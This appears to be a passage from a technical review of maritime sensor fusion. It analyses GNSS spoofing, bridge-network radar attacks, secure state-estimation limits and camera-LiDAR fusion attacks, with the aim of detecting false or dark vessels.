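DFCR works within range of one boat's radar and camera, while *Dark VesselNet* (Sharma, 2026) is a design for comparing ships' reports with satellite images over any area the user chooses. It combines Sentinel-1 radar images, Sentinel-2 optical images and AIS tracks to find "dark" vessels, which are present but missing from reliable AIS data. A large pretrained image network, which the user can replace with another, summarises each satellite image as a list of numbers. A separate part looks for long gaps in AIS tracks and for gaps that a ship could only have crossed at an impossible speed. A final network combines all of this into a score for each candidate, along with a record of the evidence.

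Two features of the design deal with problems in DFCR's scoring. The network receives a marker for each source that says whether data from it was available, so that it can distinguish an optical image with no ship in it from an image that clouds prevented. This supplies the "could not check" value that DFCR's formula lacks. Sharma also proposes to match an AIS report and a radar contact with the score

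ℓ = −½·dᵀΣ⁻¹d − η·|difference in length|,

where d is the gap in position, Σ is its expected uncertainty and η sets how much a mismatch in length counts. The first part is the normalised distance used for gating, and the second part builds the size comparison into the match itself. A report from a tanker would then match a small echo poorly from the start, instead of gaining confidence for its position before losing some for its size. Where several tracks fit a contact about equally well, Sharma recommends that the system report the ambiguity and leave it to an analyst.

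The only evidence for the system so far is 15 software tests, all of which passed. Six cover the image processing, for example by checking that a noise filter leaves a uniform image unchanged. Four cover the AIS calculations, such as whether the distance formula gives sensible answers and whether an impossible gap raises a flag. The other five check that the parts of the network accept and return data in the right form. Tests like these catch programming mistakes, but they don't show that the system works, because they don't measure how many ships it finds or how often it is wrong.

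In one comparison, Sharma gives the precision of alerts as 0.31 with satellite radar alone and 0.55 with every source combined, which would mean that just over half of the combined system's alerts were correct. These figures shouldn't count as results, because Sharma names no dataset for them and elsewhere lists the same comparison as still needing a benchmark. Even if they did count, they would show a weakness in the design, since the share of alerts with a complete record of evidence falls from 0.19 to 0.11 as sources are added, although Sharma requires complete records.

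Sharma also states that the code "handles gaps and matching, not spoofing", and that detecting spoofing would need checks on a ship's identity and track. If a ship reports a false position without interruption, there is no gap to find. The code might still leave the ship's true radar contact unmatched, but the false report itself would not trigger an alarm.

The paper's most useful contribution to testing is a measure based on how many alerts people can review. If a watch officer has time for 25 alerts in a shift, the measure is how many of the top 25 are correct. Sharma proposes reporting this figure for several numbers of alerts, and separately for coastal waters and the open sea, because docks, rocks and small boats cause more false alarms near the shore. To apply the measure to DFCR, a tester would rank all contacts from least to most trusted and count the forgeries among the first 25.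 A good result would mean more to an operator than a reduction in squared error, provided the test scenes held as many unconfirmed fishing boats and yachts as the operator's own waters.

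## Single causes that mislead several sensors at once

DFCR, DarkVesselNet and the statistical tests all treat agreement between sensors as evidence that a contact is real. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the sensors' errors are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the probability of an error in another.

If AIS and radar each give a false picture of a ship one time in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, they will be wrong together about once in a million times. If a single fault also misleads both of them one time in 10,000, they will be wrong together about 101 times in a million, and that shared fault, or common cause, accounts for 100 of those. Making either sensor more accurate, or adding a third sensor that the same fault misleads, barely changes this rate. With a third, equally accurate sensor that the fault doesn't affect, all three will be wrong together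 about once in ten million times.

A single cause can mislead sensors that use different hardware. AIS uses radio, radar uses echoes and a camera uses light, so a dirty lens or a broken antenna affects only one of them. But the positions in AIS reports come from GNSS receivers, and a ship's software uses the ship's own GNSS position to place radar and camera contacts on the chart. An attacker who spoofs GNSS therefore changes both the AIS positions and the charted positions of radar and camera contacts, without touching the radar or the camera. Sensors can also share some causes of error but not others. Two radars of the same model on different hills have different blind spots, but they may share a software fault.

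### When spoofing moves positions by five kilometres

Any error in own ship's position (e_own) carries over to its radar contacts, while a neighbouring ship's AIS report contains the error in that ship's own position (e_n). If the radar and compass are accurate, the gap between the report and the contact is

gap = e_n − e_own.

The check on board can therefore detect only a difference between the two errors. Suppose ship A is 3 kilometres east of own ship and ship B is 4 kilometres north. The table shows how four cases of GNSS spoofing affect the check on own ship and the same check at a coastal radar with a surveyed position.

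| What the spoofing does | Reports compared with own ship's radar contacts | Reports compared with the coastal radar's contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts all three ships 5 km east | A and B both match | All three reports are 5 km east of their contacts |
| Shifts only own ship 5 km east | The reports from A and B are both 5 km west of their contacts | Own ship's report is 5 km east of its contact; A and B match |
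| Shifts A and B 5 km east, but not own ship | The reports from A and B are both 5 km east of their contacts | The reports from A and B are 5 km east of their contacts; own ship matches |
| Moves all three ships to one point, 5 km east of own ship | A's report is 3 km west of its contact and B's is 4 km south | Own ship's report is 5 km from its contact, A's is 2 km and B's is 6.4 km |

When all the ships' reported positions shift equally, comparing AIS with own ship's radar shows no discrepancy. A camera doesn't reveal one either, because the neighbouring ships are still in the expected directions. DFCR would probably raise the score of every contact. The contacts are real ships, but they and own ship are all 5 kilometres from where the chart shows them.

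When only own ship's GNSS position is shifted, every neighbour's AIS report misses its radar contact by the same distance in the same direction. A system that trusted own ship's position would treat all the neighbours' reports as false. If position errors arise separately, one wrong position is more likely than ten, but interference that covers ten neighbours and not own ship could cause all ten errors at once. Own ship's radar and AIS can't distinguish a 5-kilometre shift east in its own position from a 5-kilometre shift west in everybody else's. An officer can tell them apart by comparing a lighthouse's radar echo with its charted position, because the lighthouse doesn't use GNSS.

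If spoofing moves all the ships to one point, AIS shows them on top of one another while the radar measures kilometres between them. This is closer to what a single transmitter tends to produce, because receivers that follow the same signals compute nearly the same position. Raymaker and colleagues list both false convergence and displacements of several kilometres among the effects of spoofing at sea. If the ships are really 100 metres apart, the AIS and radar separations would differ by only 100 metres, which might pass the gate.

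The coastal radar reveals the error in all four cases because its own position error is zero, which leaves a gap of e_n. This holds only if the station uses its surveyed position. If it takes its position from a GNSS receiver within reach of the interference, it can have the same position errors as a ship.

Adding more AIS feeds doesn't expose a false position computed aboard a ship, because the same position appears in every feed that receives it. Comparing feeds can rule out an error by a data provider. Raymaker and colleagues reproduced their findings with public AIS data from the United States and Denmark, so the strange tracks weren't an error by the commercial provider that supplied their main dataset.

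### What interference did to one AIS set

Real receivers don't always pass on a false position as neatly as they do in the table. *The Vulnerability of Inland Waterway AIS to GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2023) describes tests of a stand-alone AIS set for river vessels, in a laboratory and aboard a passenger ship on the Elbe in the Czech Republic.

The researchers fed the set simulated satellite signals in the laboratory and gradually increased the jamming. Its position error stayed below 2 metres without jamming, reached 35 metres under one type of jamming, and stayed below 10 metres under another. The set alerted the user only when it was losing its position altogether, not when its accuracy was falling. A radar check would also be unlikely to detect the error, because with the errors assumed earlier, a 35-metre offset scores only about 1.2 against a gate of 9.21.

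On the river, jamming made the set lose its position in all four scenarios, and the set alerted its user within 5 to 9 seconds. Other people received no alert. The ship disappeared from the screens of nearby vessels, but on the river authority's traffic server it stayed at its last reported position for more than 15 minutes, then jumped to its new position when the jamming stopped.

If both groups had also had radar, they would have drawn different conclusions from the same event. The ship would have appeared to the nearby vessels to have switched off its AIS. The river authority would have seen what looked like a ship reporting a false position, since a vessel moving at 10 kilometres an hour would be 2.5 kilometres from its frozen symbol after 15 minutes.

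The researchers then sent counterfeit signals, which deceived the AIS set in every scenario with the transmitter on the ship's deck and in none with it on the shore. The tests are therefore better evidence of how AIS reacts to spoofing than of how easily an outsider could carry it out. Nearby vessels displayed the false position. The set gave a time-synchronisation warning in only some scenarios, and when the spoofing stopped, it didn't recover until somebody restarted it by hand.

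In one scenario the traffic server kept showing the ship's true position although the AIS set was transmitting a false one. This surprised the researchers, because they and the server's operator believed that AIS was its only source of positions. The researchers couldn't explain the result, which suggests that even an operator may not know what a system depends on. In another scenario the ship's symbol drifted over land and was at one moment more than 100 kilometres from the ship.

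These results come from one AIS set on a vessel without radar. The researchers recommended repeating the tests on ships that combine AIS and radar, but had none available.

AIS faults can also resemble GNSS interference. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) proposes a method that uses coherence between vessels as evidence and allows for errors in the AIS messages themselves. The method was tested on about 966 million messages from Korean coastal waters.

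### A shared network

On a modern ship, the GNSS receiver, compass, speed log, AIS set and radar antenna often send their data over one bridge network to the radar display and the electronic chart. Any device on this network can read the messages and add its own, and the usual message formats include no way to verify the sender. The radar display also uses the ship's position and speed sensors to calculate the tracks of other ships, so false data from those sensors can distort those tracks.

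Longo, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking (and Defending) the Maritime Radar System*, tested what malicious software on such a network could do. They connected a simulated ship to a real commercial radar display and ran three attacks, 25 times each, in scenes with two to eight other ships. One attack disrupted the whole radar picture, another added a phantom ship, and the third replaced a real ship's track with a false one.

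All 75 runs succeeded by the researchers' criteria. In the disruption runs, the display lost track of ships or showed them with impossible speeds or accelerations. In the phantom runs, it tracked the phantom as a real ship and marked it as a collision danger. In the last group, a ship that own ship was overtaking appeared to be moving safely away. In the 50 runs with a false track, the speed calculated by the display was never more than 0.5 knots from the intended speed, and in 40 of them it was within 0.1 knots.

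The software also created AIS messages that agreed with the false radar picture. Comparing AIS with radar would therefore have confirmed the phantom, although nobody had transmitted a false radio message or a false echo. Walter and colleagues built DFCR on the assumption that spoofing radar signals is very difficult. That may be true for an attacker outside the ship, who has to imitate echoes, but an attacker inside the network doesn't. Getting inside isn't easy, though, because, as Longo and colleagues point out, bridge networks are typically offline and equipment varies from ship to ship.

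The preprint *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* (2022) describes a monitor that listens to a ship's radar traffic and learns how the radar normally behaves, for example how steadily the antenna turns. It then flags messages that break the pattern. The monitor reads only the header of each message, which describes the data, not the radar picture itself. It requires no changes to the ship's existing equipment.

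| Attack | Malicious messages flagged | Legitimate messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted radar picture | 29,012 of 29,012 (100%) | 967 of 816,676 (0.12%) |
| Phantom ship | 1,256 of 1,266 (99.2%) | 900 of 877,957 (0.10%) |
| False track for a real ship | 30,266 of 30,266 (100%) | 2,340 of 2,606,273 (0.09%) |

The monitor missed very little, but legitimate messages so outnumber spoofed ones that flagging even one in 1,000 of them produces many false flags. In the phantom runs, 900 of the 2,156 flagged messages, or 42%, were legitimate. On a voyage without an attack, every flag would be false. Waiting for several flags before sounding an alarm would reduce false alarms if the false flags are scattered at random, but not if a single cause produces them in bursts. The counts don't show which is the case.

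The same team designed the attacks and the monitor and tested both in one simulator, so the monitor's performance against other people's attacks is unknown. The monitor also checks only the radar's messages. If the antenna received false echoes from outside the ship, the message headers would probably look normal. GNSS spoofing would also give the monitor nothing to detect, because it changes the ship's calculated position but not the radar messages.

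### One screen and one clock

DFCR's three detectors search a single image of the operator's screens. If the program that captures this image freezes, all three detectors keep finding the same contacts in the same places, and the checks between them keep passing. After a few minutes, the system would still be confirming the old positions of ships that had moved more than a kilometre. A clock displayed in the image, or a counter that increases with each capture, would expose the fault.

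DFCR did much worse against altered pixels, which targeted the AIS and radar detectors together, than against patches, which targeted only the camera's detector. The shared image may also help explain this gap, but the two attacks differed in other ways too, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Walter and colleagues argue that manipulating several kinds of data at once is much harder than manipulating one, but this argument is weaker when the data appear in one image.

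The AIS set already supplies positions as numbers, so software doesn't need a neural network to find AIS symbols on a screen. If DFCR read those numbers directly and took radar data from the antenna, altering the screen image could not create an AIS contact. An attacker on the bridge network could still change both the AIS and radar data.

Clock errors are easier to overlook. GNSS supplies time as well as position, and in the Elbe tests the counterfeit time was wrong by between a few minutes and several hours. If a coastal station's clock is 30 seconds fast, the software moves AIS reports 30 seconds too far forward when it aligns them with the radar sweep. A ship at 12 knots then appears 185 metres ahead of its radar contact, which is outside the gate at 5 kilometres in the earlier example. A ferry at 24 knots appears 370 metres ahead, and an anchored ship shows no gap. This pattern distinguishes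 a clock error from GNSS spoofing, where the gap needn't depend on a ship's speed.

If the AIS receiver and the radar both take their time from the same wrong clock, the two errors cancel, and the station can still compare AIS and radar contacts normally. The error appears only when someone compares the station's records with a source that uses a different clock, such as a satellite image.

### Checking GNSS against the shoreline

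When the reported positions of a ship and its neighbours have all shifted together, the ship's radar can still provide evidence of the shift, because echoes from land no longer line up with the coast on the chart. Dagdilelis used this to calculate a ship's own position without GNSS. Earlier work compared AIS reports with radar contacts from shore, whereas this method compares two estimates of the ship's own position.

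The software first extracts the shoreline from a radar scan. It then tries different positions and headings for own ship, and for each one it measures the distance D from every radar point to the nearest charted shoreline. Each point receives a likelihood of the form

a·exp(−D²/2σ²) + b,

where σ is the typical error, and a and b reflect how often a point is a genuine piece of shoreline and how often it is a stray echo. The constant b prevents a few stray echoes, from passing ships for example, from ruling out the right answer. The software multiplies the likelihoods and chooses the position and heading with the highest result. It never has to decide which echo belongs to which part of the coast, so it avoids the association errors described earlier.

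A second stage matches buoys in the radar picture with buoys on the chart. In sea trials in Denmark's South Funen Archipelago, the difference from GNSS had a standard deviation of 61 metres for the shoreline method and 21 metres for the buoy method. The alarm uses only the shoreline method because many stretches of water have no suitable buoys.

The software calculates the distance between this position and the GNSS position about every five seconds. The distance normally varies with the shape of the coast and the age of the chart, so a fixed limit would cause false alarms. Instead, the detector compares two stretches of the record, 9 and 18 minutes long in the published example and separated by 10 minutes, and raises an alarm if their statistics differ too much.

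The spoofing was a simulated sideways drift of 20 metres a minute, added to the real GNSS data. In the paper's detailed example, the detector that assumes bell-curve errors took 9 minutes to raise the alarm, by which time the false position was 180 metres off. The detector that learns the distribution of errors from the data took 5.8 minutes, when the position was 116 metres off. The combined system raises an alarm as soon as either detector does.

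Such a slow drift is more likely to go unnoticed at these times. The detector that Bhatti and Humphreys tested, working with incomplete data from a yacht's own instruments, missed a drift of 30 metres a minute in every run. A 5-kilometre shift would be far easier to detect because it is about 80 times the typical error of the shoreline method.

The detection times are probably optimistic. Dagdilelis chose the window lengths that gave the fastest detection across 1,000 simulated attacks, then compared the detectors on attacks spread over the same voyage. The alarm thresholds were also meant to allow each detector only one false alarm a year, or about one in 6.4 million measurements, but a voyage lasting hours contains only thousands. The rule for choosing the threshold therefore returns the highest value in the normal data, and the true rate of false alarms could be much higher.

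If a receiver loses its signal and keeps repeating its last position, the distance between the ship's reported and actual positions grows at the ship's speed, which is 370 metres a minute at 12 knots. The detector should therefore raise the alarm much sooner than it did for the simulated drift. The paper derives this from the formula but doesn't report a test.

Even this method has hidden dependencies. Dagdilelis had no other record of the ship's true position at sea, so GNSS served as the reference for fitting the shoreline model and measuring its errors. Any GNSS error during that work would have been built into the model. For simplicity, the calculations also treat the errors of two buoys as independent, although Dagdilelis acknowledges that they are at least partly correlated because the same radar measures both. Averaging two positions with 21-metre errors would cut the error to about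 15 metres if the errors were independent, but leave it at 21 metres if they were identical.

### Dependencies to audit

Diagrams of a system can be wrong or out of date, as the Elbe tests showed. A more reliable audit replays recorded data with one input deliberately changed, for example with 5 kilometres added to own ship's position, and notes which contacts move and which checks react. If several sensors move together and no check reacts, the auditor has found a common cause. The audit should cover at least these dependencies:

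- Own ship's position, including its use in placing radar and camera contacts on the chart. At a shore station, the auditor should confirm that the software uses the surveyed position.
- Heading, especially if it comes from a satellite compass, which uses GNSS and may fail together with the position.
- Time, including which devices take it from GNSS and what they do when it jumps.
- The network that carries the data, and whether one compromised computer could change both the AIS messages and the radar picture.
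- Any display, screen recording or combined image that more than one detector uses.
- AIS data feeds that look separate but carry messages from the same ships or receivers.
- The data that served as the truth during calibration and training. A radar that somebody aligned using AIS, or a network that learned from AIS labels, may have absorbed errors from the reports it is supposed to check.
- The electronic chart, if the system compares radar echoes with the coast.
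- Suppliers and technicians who can update or reconfigure several sensors at once.

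## Attackers who make several sensors agree

Once a system's sensors share no dependencies, an attacker has to deceive them one by one. Control engineers have shown that if several sensors each measure a ship's whole position, one uncompromised sensor is enough to expose the deception, because its reading won't match the others. The system can work out the ship's true position only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors.

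### Detecting a false picture and correcting it

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that software cannot reliably correct false readings in systems such as power grids and factories if an attacker may control half or more of the sensors. For example, if half of the sensors place a ship at A and the other half place it at B, the data are the same whichever group is false, so no software can tell which position is right. If the attacker controls fewer than half, only the true position can have the support of most sensors. Yang and Lv (2021), in *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, proved the same limit for the simplest case, in which every sensor measures the same quantity.

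Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) showed in *On Redundant Observability* that software can detect false data from any q sensors if and only if the remaining sensors are enough to determine the answer, whichever q sensors are false. If every sensor measures the ship's full position, one unaffected sensor is enough.

| Sensors | Most compromised sensors that the system can always detect | Most compromised sensors that it can always correct |
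|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose a port compares AIS, a coastal radar and a pair of cameras on separate hills, which locate a ship where their bearings cross. A tanker is 10 kilometres away, but its AIS report places it at 15. By day, the radar and the cameras both place it at 10 kilometres, so a majority rule gives the right position. If the attacker has also moved the tanker's radar contact to 15 kilometres, AIS and radar agree, and the majority rule gives the wrong position. The cameras still place the tanker at 10 kilometres, so software could raise an alarm about the disagreement.

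At night, ordinary cameras show nothing, so the software can compare only AIS and radar. If only the AIS report is false, the software can detect the mismatch but can't tell which position is right. If the attacker controls both sensors and makes them agree, the comparison can't reveal the spoofing.

A single camera helps less than the pair because it measures direction well but distance poorly. The general form of the result covers such sensors by counting, for each way the ship's position could be wrong, the sensors whose readings would change. Detecting q compromised sensors requires a count above q in every case, and correcting them requires a count above 2q. With AIS, a radar and one camera, a sideways displacement changes all three readings, so the system can detect two compromised sensors and correct one. A displacement directly towards or away from the camera changes only the AIS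 and radar readings, so the system can detect one compromised sensor but can't correct it, because the camera can't show whether AIS or radar has the wrong distance.

Fawzi and colleagues also let software combine readings over time, using a known model of how the object moves. This can help when a sensor measures only part of what the system needs to know, but the benefit stops growing once there are as many readings as unknowns. For a ship with two coordinates of position and two of velocity, taking more than four readings doesn't increase the number of compromised sensors that the system can correct for.

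They assumed that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey that restates the condition, defends this assumption by arguing that taking over a sensor is slow compared with how quickly software updates its estimate. Yang and Lv dropped the assumption and let the attacker switch from one sensor to another, provided that fewer than half are false at any moment.

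*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) claims that correction is possible even when the attacker controls half of the sensors or more. But as the paper describes its theorem, the software calculates a set of candidates that includes the true state. With one false sensor out of two, the candidates would be the two reported positions, and the data wouldn't show which was true. A patrol aircraft could still check those two places instead of searching a wide area, but this isn't correction in the sense that Fawzi and colleagues meant.

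All of these results count sensors that an attacker deceives separately. If spoofed GNSS misleads several at once, they should count as one.

### What measurement errors let through

Fawzi and colleagues assumed that uncompromised sensors are perfectly accurate, but real sensors never agree exactly. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) describes three sensors, one of which an attacker controls. If there were no measurement errors, the two uncompromised sensors would give identical readings, and the majority would give the exact answer. Measurement errors make those two disagree as well, so a difference between sensors does not prove an attack.

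An attacker can keep a false reading within this margin. Lee and colleagues compare each sensor with the combined estimate and raise an alarm if any difference exceeds √n times the largest possible error, where n is the number of sensors. Suppose two sensors each measure a ship's distance to within 50 metres. Their estimate is the average, so the alarm sounds when the readings are more than 141 metres apart. If ordinary errors happen to offset 100 metres of a false shift, the attacker can move one reading by up to 241 metres without raising the alarm.

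Correction also becomes approximate. Yang and Lv assume that at most q of n sensors give false readings, and they examine every group of n − q sensors. For each group they calculate the average reading and the largest deviation from it, then use the average of the group whose largest deviation is smallest. They prove that this average is off by at most three times the largest measurement error, however extreme the false readings are.

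With three sensors and errors of up to 50 metres, the worst case is somewhat better than that. Suppose the two genuine readings are wrong by 50 metres in opposite directions. An attacker who places a false reading just under 100 metres beyond one of them creates a pair that is slightly closer together than the genuine pair. The software picks this pair, and its answer is wrong by nearly 100 metres. A false reading several kilometres away would have no effect.

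An older method, published by Keith Marzullo in 1990, uses ranges instead of averages. Each sensor supplies a range wide enough to contain the true value. If at most one of three sensors is false, the true value must lie where at least two ranges overlap. Suppose a radar places a ship between 9.90 and 10.10 kilometres away, a pair of cameras places it between 9.80 and 10.20, and a false AIS report places it between 10.15 and 10.17. The radar and camera ranges overlap from 9.90 to 10.10, and the AIS and camera ranges overlap from 10.15 to 10.17. The method returns the shortest range that covers both overlaps, 9.90 to 10.17, so the false report lengthens the result by 70 metres. A false report of 15 kilometres would overlap neither of the other ranges, and the method would ignore it.

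Mishra and colleagues look for a group of sensors whose readings stay consistent with one another over a long period. They prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than that of the least accurate group the attacker could leave untouched, and that their method comes arbitrarily close to this limit. In a simple case with typical errors of 10, 30 and 60 metres, combining all three sensors gives an error of about 9 metres. If the attacker controls the most accurate sensor, combining the other two gives about 27 metres, so the attack reduces accuracy even after the system has identified and discarded the false sensor.

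### All sensors, any sensor, or two out of three

Software also has to decide whether an object exists. It could accept a ship only if every sensor shows it, if at least one does, or if a certain number do. The table compares these rules for three sensors, assuming that each independently detects 95% of real ships and shows a stray contact at a given empty spot 2% of the time.

| Rule | Sensors an attacker must deceive to invent a ship | Sensors an attacker must deceive to hide a ship | Real ships accepted | Stray contacts accepted |
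|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 1 | 85.7% | 0.0008% |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | 99.3% | 0.12% |
| Any one | 1 | 3 | 99.99% | 5.9% |

If the rule requires k of n sensors to confirm a ship, an attacker must deceive k of them to invent a ship and n − k + 1 to hide one. These numbers add up to n + 1, so changing k makes one attack harder and the other easier. Making both harder requires more sensors.

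How much agreement to require between sensors depends on the decision. A program that steers an uncrewed boat should avoid anything that even one sensor shows, because a needless turn usually does less harm than a collision. An attacker can exploit that caution by faking obstacles, but the result is a delay or a detour. A coastguard deciding whether to believe an AIS report can reasonably require a radar or camera contact too. Requiring AIS, radar and camera all to agree is unsuitable for almost any purpose at sea, because it rejects every boat that doesn't transmit AIS, and many aren't required to.

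### Why AIS shouldn't have an equal vote

A two-out-of-three rule is meant to make an attacker deceive two sensors, but it assumes that all three are equally hard to deceive. AIS is by far the easiest to forge or switch off, so in practice the attacker has to deceive only one of the harder sensors. If those are radar and a camera, someone inventing a ship can forge an AIS signal and then needs only a false radar or camera contact. A crew hiding its own ship can switch off AIS and then needs to defeat only the radar or the camera.

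A better method weighs each match by how much it changes the odds that the ship is real, as the earlier calculation did for missing contacts. Every phantom that starts as a false AIS message has an AIS report, so the report barely changes those odds. A radar match multiplies them by 47.5 (95% divided by 2%) at the rates assumed in the table of rules.

That figure leaves out coordinated spoofing. If one phantom in ten comes with a false radar contact created by the attacker, the probability that a phantom matches a contact rises from 2% to 11.8%, and a match multiplies the odds that the ship is real by only 8. As with a shared fault, a more accurate radar would barely change this.

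Adding a camera helps less than its accuracy suggests if attackers who can deceive the radar can often deceive the camera too. Suppose half of them can, and the camera is otherwise as good as the radar. Matches from both sensors then multiply the odds that an AIS report is genuine by about 18, compared with about 2,260 if only chance could produce a false match. If half of the AIS reports in an area are false, a report that matches both sensors has about a 95% chance of being genuine, instead of more than 99.9%.

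These shares are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones. An operator can still use the calculation to see how quickly agreement between sensors loses value as coordinated attacks become more common, and to avoid assigning scores that this kind of evidence can't justify.

If one particular sensor is known to be secure, a defender no longer has to rely on a majority of sensors. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, use secure sensors to calculate which readings would be possible without an attack. They also calculate which readings each suspected attack could produce, then make small changes to the vehicle's control commands to separate the two sets. Once the sets no longer overlap, the attack cannot go undetected. They tested the method only in a simulation of a drone whose GNSS and laser scanner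 were both under attack. A ship might do something similar by making small changes of course, but a coastal station cannot, because it does not move.

### Experiments with road vehicles

The most detailed measurements of attacks on combined sensors come from research on self-driving cars. Many of these cars compare camera images with readings from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. The two work together much like a ship's camera and radar, but over tens of metres instead of kilometres.

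In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) altered the shape of ordinary road objects, such as a traffic cone, until software that combines camera and lidar data missed them. Changing the shape works against both sensors because it alters the laser echoes and the camera image. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in tests on three kinds of object, each in 100 recorded road scenes, against the fusion software of two open-source driving systems. In a driving simulator, a car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

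Cao and colleagues also made physical copies of their objects. A LiDAR on a real vehicle failed to detect one of them in 107 of 108 frames. They tested the camera and LiDAR together only in miniature, where the object escaped both in 85–90% of 20 positions. They had full knowledge of the software they were attacking. Objects designed against one system fooled others about 75% of the time, so an attacker without that knowledge might do nearly as well. However, the software is now more than five years old.

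In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) added false LiDAR points to invent objects where the camera showed nothing. Against three programs that combine data from the two sensors, the attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time. A fourth program, EPNET, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. This is good evidence that comparing sensors works against an attacker who can deceive only one of them.

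Hallyburton and colleagues placed false LiDAR points in line with a real car, either in front of it or behind it. The camera showed a car in that direction and couldn't measure its distance well enough to contradict the LiDAR. The researchers ran more than 75 million simulated attacks on seven programs, including the four that combine both sensors, and tried an eighth in a driving simulator. All eight were vulnerable. In six of the seven programs, nearly every real car 15 to 60 metres away could serve as cover for a false object, and the seventh did better only beyond 40 metres. These results count a car if at least one of many combinations worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

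A physical test with a real LiDAR showed that false points could appear at chosen distances along the line to a car. The attack was not fully demonstrated with both the attacker and the target car moving.

The same weakness should exist at sea. A false radar contact on the same bearing as a real vessel, but a few kilometres behind it, could pass a loose camera check. A second camera some distance away would expose the false contact, because from there the real ship would be in a different direction.

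In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching false objects, or phantoms, into the camera images and LiDAR data of 400 recorded road scenes. Half the phantoms were vehicles and half were pedestrians. They counted a phantom as accepted if the software detected an object of the right kind in the right place with a confidence above 0.5.

| Phantom | Accepted | Mean confidence of accepted phantoms | Median |
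|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 176 of 200 (88%) | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Pedestrian | 166 of 200 (83%) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Both | 342 of 400 (85.5%) | 0.66 | not given |

The experiment doesn't show how much the false camera image contributed, because Khan and Hasan didn't run the same scenes with only the LiDAR data or only the image altered. They say their software attaches camera information to the laser points and passes the result to a detector called PointPillars. Hallyburton and colleagues list PointPillars as a LiDAR-only program, and found that such programs were vulnerable to false laser points alone, at least at short range. A phantom in the LiDAR data alone might therefore have scored just as well. Testing each scene with neither sensor altered, with each one altered alone and with both altered would settle the question.

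Other details make the 85.5% hard to interpret. Khan and Hasan copied the phantoms from real cars and pedestrians in the same collection of recordings, so the phantoms closely resembled the objects the detector was built to find. They don't give its detection rate for real objects at the same distances. If it misses one real car in eight, the result for vehicles would mean that the phantoms were as convincing as real cars. Half of the accepted pedestrian phantoms had confidence scores between 0.5 and 0.56, so a slightly higher threshold would have rejected many of them, along with some real people.

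Khan and Hasan name simulation as their main limitation. They inserted the effects of a successful attack directly into the data, so they skipped the hardest part, which is producing both effects in the world at the right place and time. Their experiment tests how software handles data that already agree, but not whether an attacker could make them agree.

Few other studies could fill this gap. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies, published between 2019 and 2025, of attacks on road-vehicle sensors. Most covered attacks on one sensor at a time, only a few covered attacks on fused sensors, and real-world testing was limited.

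### Decoys and disguises at sea

Navies were making sensors agree on false targets long before neural networks. On the night of 5 June 1944, British bombers dropped clouds of foil over the Channel that looked on German radar like fleets heading for beaches far from Normandy. Small boats beneath them carried reflectors to strengthen the echoes. Darkness kept lookouts from contradicting the radar, so the deception had to work on only one main sensor. Even so, specially trained crews had to fly exact patterns for hours. The Germans responded to the false fleet off Boulogne but seem to have responded little to the one further west.

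A decoy can mislead more than one sensor because it is a real object. A small raft or barge with a reflector can return as strong an echo as a much larger ship, and both a coastal radar and a SAR satellite will detect it. A false AIS message reporting a tanker at that position would then match both detections. The decoy can imitate a tanker's brightness more easily than its size. In a satellite radar image with 20-metre resolution, a 250-metre tanker appears as a long shape, while a small decoy appears as a bright spot that may spread over neighbouring cells. A camera at close range or a sharp optical image would show the difference.

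Transmitted signals can also alter SAR images. Powerful ground-based military radars that use the same band as Sentinel-1 leave bright stripes across some of its images, but the stripes are obvious interference and look nothing like ships. A convincing false ship would have to imitate the changing echo of a real one throughout the satellite's pass. Public research on false SAR targets relies largely on theory and simulation, so it doesn't show how often such a ship would deceive an analyst.

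Camouflage mostly works on cameras and human eyes. During the First World War, Britain painted merchant ships in bold, clashing "dazzle" patterns to make submarine commanders misjudge their course. The Admiralty found no clear evidence that this reduced losses. More recently, some Russian warships in the Black Sea have had dark paint at the bow and stern, apparently to make them look shorter. Such paint might spoil a camera's estimate of a ship's length or cause a detector to misclassify it, but ordinary paint hardly changes a radar echo. A size check that uses radar or SAR would still compare the ship's true length with its AIS report.

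None of these cases gives a success rate against software that compares AIS, radar and camera contacts. The closest maritime experiment is the network attack by Longo and colleagues, which used no camera, decoy or transmitted signal.

### What agreement costs the attacker

The road experiments give some support to Walter and colleagues' argument that several sensors are much harder to deceive than one. The attacker Khan and Hasan describe would need a clear line of sight to both of the car's sensors, an estimate of how the sensors are aligned with each other, and signals that arrive within about a tenth of a second. The attacker would also have to keep correcting the signals as the car moved.

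A ship's radar is slower, so the timing would be less strict, but the distances are greater and a false contact has to last much longer before anyone believes it. A second radar elsewhere can also help expose the deception, because a false echo made for one radar appears in the wrong place on another, or not at all. Adding AIS phantoms takes an attacker very little extra effort, but each extra physical contact needs its own decoy or its own signals.

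Attackers need much less effort when one action affects several sensors. Cao and colleagues needed to alter only one object, and Longo and colleagues needed access to only one network. A ship that borrows another's identity doesn't need to forge a contact at all. Making sensors agree is therefore hardest for a phantom in open water that several radars and cameras can observe from different places, and easiest for a real ship with a false name.

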